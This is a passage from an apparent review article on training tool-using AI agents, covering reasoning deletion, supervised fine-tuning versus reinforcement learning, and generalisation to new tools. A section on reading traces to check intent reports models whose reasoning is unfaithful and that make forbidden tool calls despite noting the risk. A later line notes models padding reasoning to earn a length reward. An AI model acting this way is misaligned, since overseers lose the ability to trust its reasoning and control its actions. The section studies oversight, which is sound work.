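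Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, found that deleting reasoning could even improve performance. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80 long tasks involving code, office work, security and websites. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.627 with all the reasoning kept, 0.718 when a program deleted each step's reasoning after the agent had acted on it, and 0.738 with only the most predictable passages deleted.

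This doesn't mean the agent could do without reasoning, because it still reasoned before every action, and its earlier calls and their results stayed in the input. Nearly two thirds of the gain from deleting all the earlier reasoning came from the security tasks, while the score on code hardly changed. Removing a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average, to 0.680, and removing 40% gave nearly the same result, which suggests the baseline score may have been unusually low. On the full set of 260 tasks, where the researchers tested only the selective method, the gain shrank to 0.019, and scores fell in every area except security.

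In more controlled tests by Wang and colleagues, removing all the earlier reasoning partway through an office task lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. Clearing an agent's reasoning after it had saved the relevant code to a file made no difference to the score. Old reasoning seems worth keeping while it is the only record of a conclusion the agent still needs.

### Reading traces to check an agent's intent

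People who supervise agents sometimes read their reasoning to catch harmful actions before they happen. The swap experiment partly supports this practice, since a plan in the current trace can strongly affect the next command. For example, a plan to delete a customer's records is a good reason to stop the agent. The plan deserves more attention than the justification, because changing the stated facts hardly altered what the agent did.

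An acceptable trace is weak evidence that an action is safe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases in which a model explicitly mentions a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. It also cites earlier work in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning even on ordinary questions that were not designed to provoke it. Such cases were rare and most reasoning was still informative, but the paper concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

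Fluent explanations from a student fine-tuned on post-hoc rationales also call for caution, because the student may have learned only the style. None of these studies compares the faithfulness of models trained on such rationales with that of models trained on reasoning written before the call. A developer could make this comparison by running Mouseli and Moayedi's swap test on pairs of requests that need different tools.

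An agent trained only on tool calls writes no reasoning for a developer to read, and a probe can't yet replace that reasoning. In the file experiment, Qwen3-8B could report almost perfectly whether a file was locked if its lock hadn't changed, but without reasoning it still tried to move these files when they were locked. With either training method, the program that runs the agent's tools can inspect each call, and it should block forbidden calls regardless of the reasoning before them.

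## How reasoning in the fine-tuning data affects later reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is often followed by reinforcement learning (RL), as in ToolMaster. Unlike imitation, RL trains the model on its own reasoning and calls, and it usually rewards only the resulting call or answer.

RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries some of the time, and the SFT data largely determine what it tries at first. If SFT has taught a model to call tools carelessly, most of its calls will fail. RL may then teach the model to stop calling tools, even where a careful call would have helped.

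### The same reinforcement learning from three starting points

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, tested how supervised fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, answers questions about images such as charts and geometry diagrams. Its two tools are Zoom, which enlarges part of the image, and Code, which runs Python that the model writes.

They built three SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each. Each dataset had 750 examples that used Zoom, 750 that used Code, and the same 500 that used no tool. The tool examples contained one call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The datasets had roughly equal amounts of text, so those with more calls had less reasoning before each call.

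All three models then went through the same RL, which rewarded only correct final answers. The test had 6,431 questions from five benchmarks, and the models could choose whether to use tools.

| Calls per tool example | Reasoning tokens before each call | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | Attempts using tools, after SFT and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 59.34% | 67.67% | 67.72% → 75.04% |
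| 2–3 | 302 | 47.43% | 67.66% | 58.50% → 20.82% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 43.45% | 66.24% | 50.60% → 5.38% |

The models ended with similar accuracy, but one used tools on three quarters of the questions and another almost never did. Hu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the reasoning before each call. In the third model, the few attempts that still used tools after RL had more reasoning before the first call (385 tokens on average, up from 266).

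This comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of reasoning from the effect of the number of calls. An attempt with five calls can go wrong in more places than an attempt with one, however carefully the model reasons. The examples with many calls may also have come from harder questions.

Models can keep using tools after RL even when the tools don't improve their scores. The first model called tools often, but it scored 67.67% with them and 67.66% when the researchers removed them. Removing the tools raised the second model's score from 67.66% to 70.56%, the best result of the three.

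### When tool use grows or disappears

Hu and colleagues explain these changes with a simplified mathematical model of RL. For a single question, I is the share of attempts that use tools, C is the success rate of those attempts, and D is the success rate of attempts without tools. The overall success rate is A = IC + (1 − I)D. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and its probability p changes at the rate (R − A)p. Correct attempts therefore become more likely and incorrect ones less likely. From this they prove that

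dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The first two factors can't be negative, so tool use grows when attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and shrinks when they succeed less often. If half of all attempts use tools, and 40% of these succeed compared with 60% of the others, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05. Tool use is falling by 5 percentage points per unit of time, though a unit of time doesn't correspond to any fixed number of training updates.

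Meanwhile, the success rate of the tool-using attempts rises at the rate C(1 − C), which is 0.24 in this example. RL can therefore make tool use more accurate and less common at the same time. The theorem also supports improving the SFT data, because it implies that an SFT model that starts with higher A and C than another stays at least as high on both throughout RL.

Reasoning doesn't appear in the equation, so it matters only if it raises C relative to D, which an experiment has to establish. The equation also seems to predict a milder decline than the third model's. In the example, 20% of all attempts use tools and are correct, and 30% are correct without tools. If training continued until only correct attempts remained, 40% of them would still use tools. Real RL updates weights that all questions share, so failures with tools on some questions may discourage tool use on others.

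### Keeping the examples with the most reasoning per call

Hu and colleagues' next experiment came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. From the dataset with at least four calls per tool example, they kept the tool examples with the most reasoning per call on average and some of the examples without tools. These 320 examples contained about a quarter of the original training text. The average reasoning per call rose from 161 to 263 tokens, while the average number of calls fell only slightly, from 5.02 to 4.82. The model went through the smaller dataset four times, so the total amount of training text stayed about the same.

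They also built two random selections with the same number of tokens as the filtered set. The first had the same number of Zoom, Code and tool-free examples as the filtered set. The second did too, and also approximately matched the filtered set's sources, number of calls and example lengths. The table gives accuracy after RL, in per cent.

| SFT data | V*Bench | ChartQA | MathVista | WeMath | CharXiv | All questions |
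|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 84.29 | 85.48 | 65.10 | 57.30 | 31.40 | 66.24 |
| Most reasoning per call | 86.91 | 87.72 | 68.90 | 60.57 | 38.40 | 69.75 |
| Random | 81.68 | 82.20 | 66.90 | 60.34 | 35.80 | 66.67 |
| Random, closely matched | 85.34 | 87.16 | 67.40 | 57.14 | 38.80 | 68.39 |

Filtering improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, and by 3.5 points overall. The results with random selections suggest that much of this gain came from something other than the selection by reasoning. Repeating a small random set added 0.4 points, and matching the mix of examples more closely added another 1.7, which leaves 1.4 points for the selection by reasoning.

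Hu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. The filtered data averaged 69.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the full dataset averaged 67.47%, with a standard deviation of 1.08. It is therefore fairly certain that filtering helps, though the gain is closer to 2 points than 3.5. They report only one run for the closely matched selection, so its 1.4-point deficit could be due to chance.

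In a further test, the researchers kept the calls but shortened the reasoning in a larger filtered set of 720 examples. They deleted the middle of each passage before a call, about half of its text. Accuracy after RL fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. Lù and Reddy's shortened traces also did harm, but those traces broke off at the end. Here the last sentence before each call remained, so unfinished thoughts can't fully explain the harm. The researchers showed the model the shortened examples twice as often to equalise the amount of reasoning, but this also doubled its exposure to the calls, which may have had an effect of its own.

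Hu and colleagues found that selecting examples by total length of reasoning worked less well than selecting them by length of reasoning per call, with an accuracy of only 65.15%. Many of the examples selected by total length could rank highly just because they contained many calls, each with little explanation.

Filtering improved the score only when the models had tools. Without tools, the model trained on the filtered dataset scored 68.57% and the one trained on the full dataset scored 68.90%. Access to tools raised the score of the model trained on filtered data by 1.18 points and lowered that of the model trained on the full dataset by 2.66 points.

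To find out what had improved, the researchers had another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judge samples of tool use after RL.

| Judged correct or appropriate | MathVista, full and filtered data | WeMath, full and filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to make the first call | 62.5% → 46.9% | 18.2% → 43.8% |
| Tool and arguments | 21.5% → 35.5% | 57.1% → 65.6% |
| Use of the result from Code | 41.9% → 71.3% | 58.5% → 84.2% |

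Filtering seems to have helped more with making and using calls than with deciding whether to call at all. In one chart question, the models trained on the full and filtered datasets chose the same tool, but the model trained on the full dataset mistook the 4G revenue of 540 for the total revenue. The model trained on the filtered data first added the revenue from all four generations of mobile network to get 815, so its code calculated the right percentage. The first row of the table is weak evidence either way, because most of its percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests samples of about 32 attempts.

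The advantage of filtering persisted when the researchers doubled the length of RL, and it also appeared with a second model, Qwen3.5-4B. The experiments support giving reasons for each call, but they didn't test call-only data or unfamiliar tools, since every version of the SFT data contained reasoning and both tools appeared in training. They also don't show that examples with many calls are bad preparation for RL. Hu and colleagues cite another project, ASTER, which found that such examples can be a good starting point.

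### Reinforcement learning without imitation first

A developer can also skip SFT. In Tool-N1, RL alone matched trace training followed by RL, and *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage in skipping SFT. It used 4,000 examples from ToolACE, xLAM and a version of Hammer's data with randomised tool names. Its RL required the model to reason and gave partial credit for correct tool names, parameter names and values. Its SFT data included reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison is with trace training, not call-only training. The table gives overall BFCL scores in per cent.

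| Model | Before training | Trace SFT | Trace SFT on 400 examples, then RL | Trace SFT on 4,000 examples, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 40.93 | 42.63 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 46.42 | 47.82 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 39.25 | 35.18 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 42.54 | 45.50 | 44.10 |

RL alone did best on all three Qwen models, but on Llama it only equalled SFT with reasoning traces. Models that started with SFT earned higher rewards during RL but did worse on the tests, which Qian and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

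The SFT baseline warrants caution because training on the traces made the 7-billion-parameter model worse, whereas traces from the same teacher helped Qwen2.5 models in Tool-N1. The results table may also contain a copying error, because the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models have identical scores in six of seven columns after SFT on 400 examples.

Qian and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model in two unfamiliar situations, making calls in programming languages absent from training and rejecting irrelevant tools. RL alone did best in both, but its advantage in rejecting irrelevant tools doesn't hold across models. RL alone rejected them more often than trace SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model (84.85% against 75.12%) and the 7-billion-parameter one (76.68% against 72.32%), but less often on the smallest Qwen model (56.44% against 71.34%) and on Llama (62.23% against 78.25%).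 Neither test measures whether a model can choose an unfamiliar tool from several plausible ones.

Rewarding longer reasoning during RL lowered the smallest model's BFCL score from 46.20% to 33.23% and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 52.98% to 48.89%, but raised Llama's slightly. This is compatible with the PRIOR results, because a model can earn a length reward by padding its reasoning, whereas a long passage in a good example may contain something worth learning.

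### Choosing among 886 new tools

*AutoTool* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage method on tools not used in training. The researchers collected 1,346 tools for running code, searching and processing images, and trained on 460 of them. An expert model wrote a rationale for each tool choice in the training examples after the choice had been made.

AutoTool writes a reason for its choice of tool, then produces a vector instead of the tool's name. The program compares this vector with one computed from each tool's description and is more likely to choose tools whose vectors are closer. A new tool therefore needs only a description to become available. Training starts with SFT and RL on whole runs, then continues with a stage that concentrates on choosing tools.

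For the hardest test, Zou and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-8B model only the 886 new tools.

| Agent | AIME24 (mathematics) | HotpotQA (search) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTool, new tools only | 66.7% | 43.8% | 77.9% | 84.3% |
| ReTool | 66.7% | 21.4% | 71.5% | 64.7% |
| Search-R1 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 73.5% |

ReTool specialises in running code and Search-R1 in searching, so neither is a fair baseline outside its own field. AutoTool did about as well as ReTool on mathematics and about as well as Search-R1 on search. Its scores on AIME24 and HotpotQA fell by less than 2% when it lost access to the familiar tools, which is more informative than these comparisons.

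This is good evidence that the agent can use new tools, but some of them may do much the same job as familiar ones, such as one search engine replacing another. Zou and colleagues also report that AutoTool often chose new tools when it had the whole library, but random selection would usually do the same because new tools make up two thirds of the library.

The test on new tools includes no model trained by SFT alone, so it doesn't show which stage made the difference. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues removed the reasons for choosing tools from the training data. Models trained with the reasons did better on the tasks and had 13.5% more successful tool executions. The researchers don't report this comparison separately for new tools.

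### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Many of these researchers cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. The first task is a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second is street navigation, with compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

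RL and further SFT started from the same partly trained model. In the text versions of the tasks, RL raised accuracy under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0% in the card game and from 80.8% to 91.8% in navigation. Further SFT lowered it to 3.4% and 1.3%.

But RL worked only after the right amount of SFT. Without any SFT, RL failed because the base model's answers were too disorganised to score. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, and RL couldn't correct it.

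In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalization after supervised fine-tuning to training instructions that never change. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with moves called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions renamed the moves, models trained on answers alone failed completely. When the researchers gave the new instructions but accepted the old names, the Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new names, much as an agent might call `convert_currency` when only `fx_quote` is available.

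They tried two remedies: randomly renaming the moves in each training example, and adding reasoning traces. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent, averaged over three tests for renamed moves and three for harder puzzles. The last column is for a card game like Chu and colleagues', with larger numbers than any in training.

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles | Card game, larger numbers |
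|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 | 2 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91 | 88 | 32 | 3 |
| Traces | 100 | 58 | 46 | 80 |
| Traces, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 57 | 84 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 67 | 27 | 69 |

Varied instructions helped more with new names, while reasoning traces helped more with harder problems. If the same holds for tools, randomised names might be enough to handle a renamed tool, but traces would matter more when the decision itself is harder.

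SFT with both remedies beat RL in every column, but the RL baseline may have been weak, since on Llama it solved only 43% of the original puzzles. The traces also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained by RL on the same tasks, so SFT was partly imitating a model trained by RL.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces. Ren's team fine-tuned models on 20,480 math problems, with and without the long reasoning before each worked solution. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 63.3% on science questions when trained with the reasoning and 48.3% when trained without it. On programming, it scored 55.1% and 40.3%, respectively. The reasoning helped the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base with science but not with programming.

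Performance outside mathematics often fell early in training and recovered later, so a short experiment can make trace training look worse than it is. The larger model trained with reasoning followed instructions slightly less well than the one trained without it (68.9% against 71.7%), and its safety declined much more.

According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SFT has also had less data than RL. In their setup, RL produced eight attempts per mathematical problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. When SFT used as many attempts as RL, including incorrect ones, it did about as well as RL on tasks outside mathematics. It did better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from an RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. As in the Sokoban experiment, the best SFT data depended on earlier RL.

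*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats RL's advantage in generalization as real and tries to reduce it by filtering the SFT data. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes a study that traced some methods' reported gains over SFT followed by RL to bugs in the training software. Once the bugs were fixed, the simple two-stage method did best. ToolRL's poor results for that method therefore need replication before developers treat them as a reason to skip SFT.
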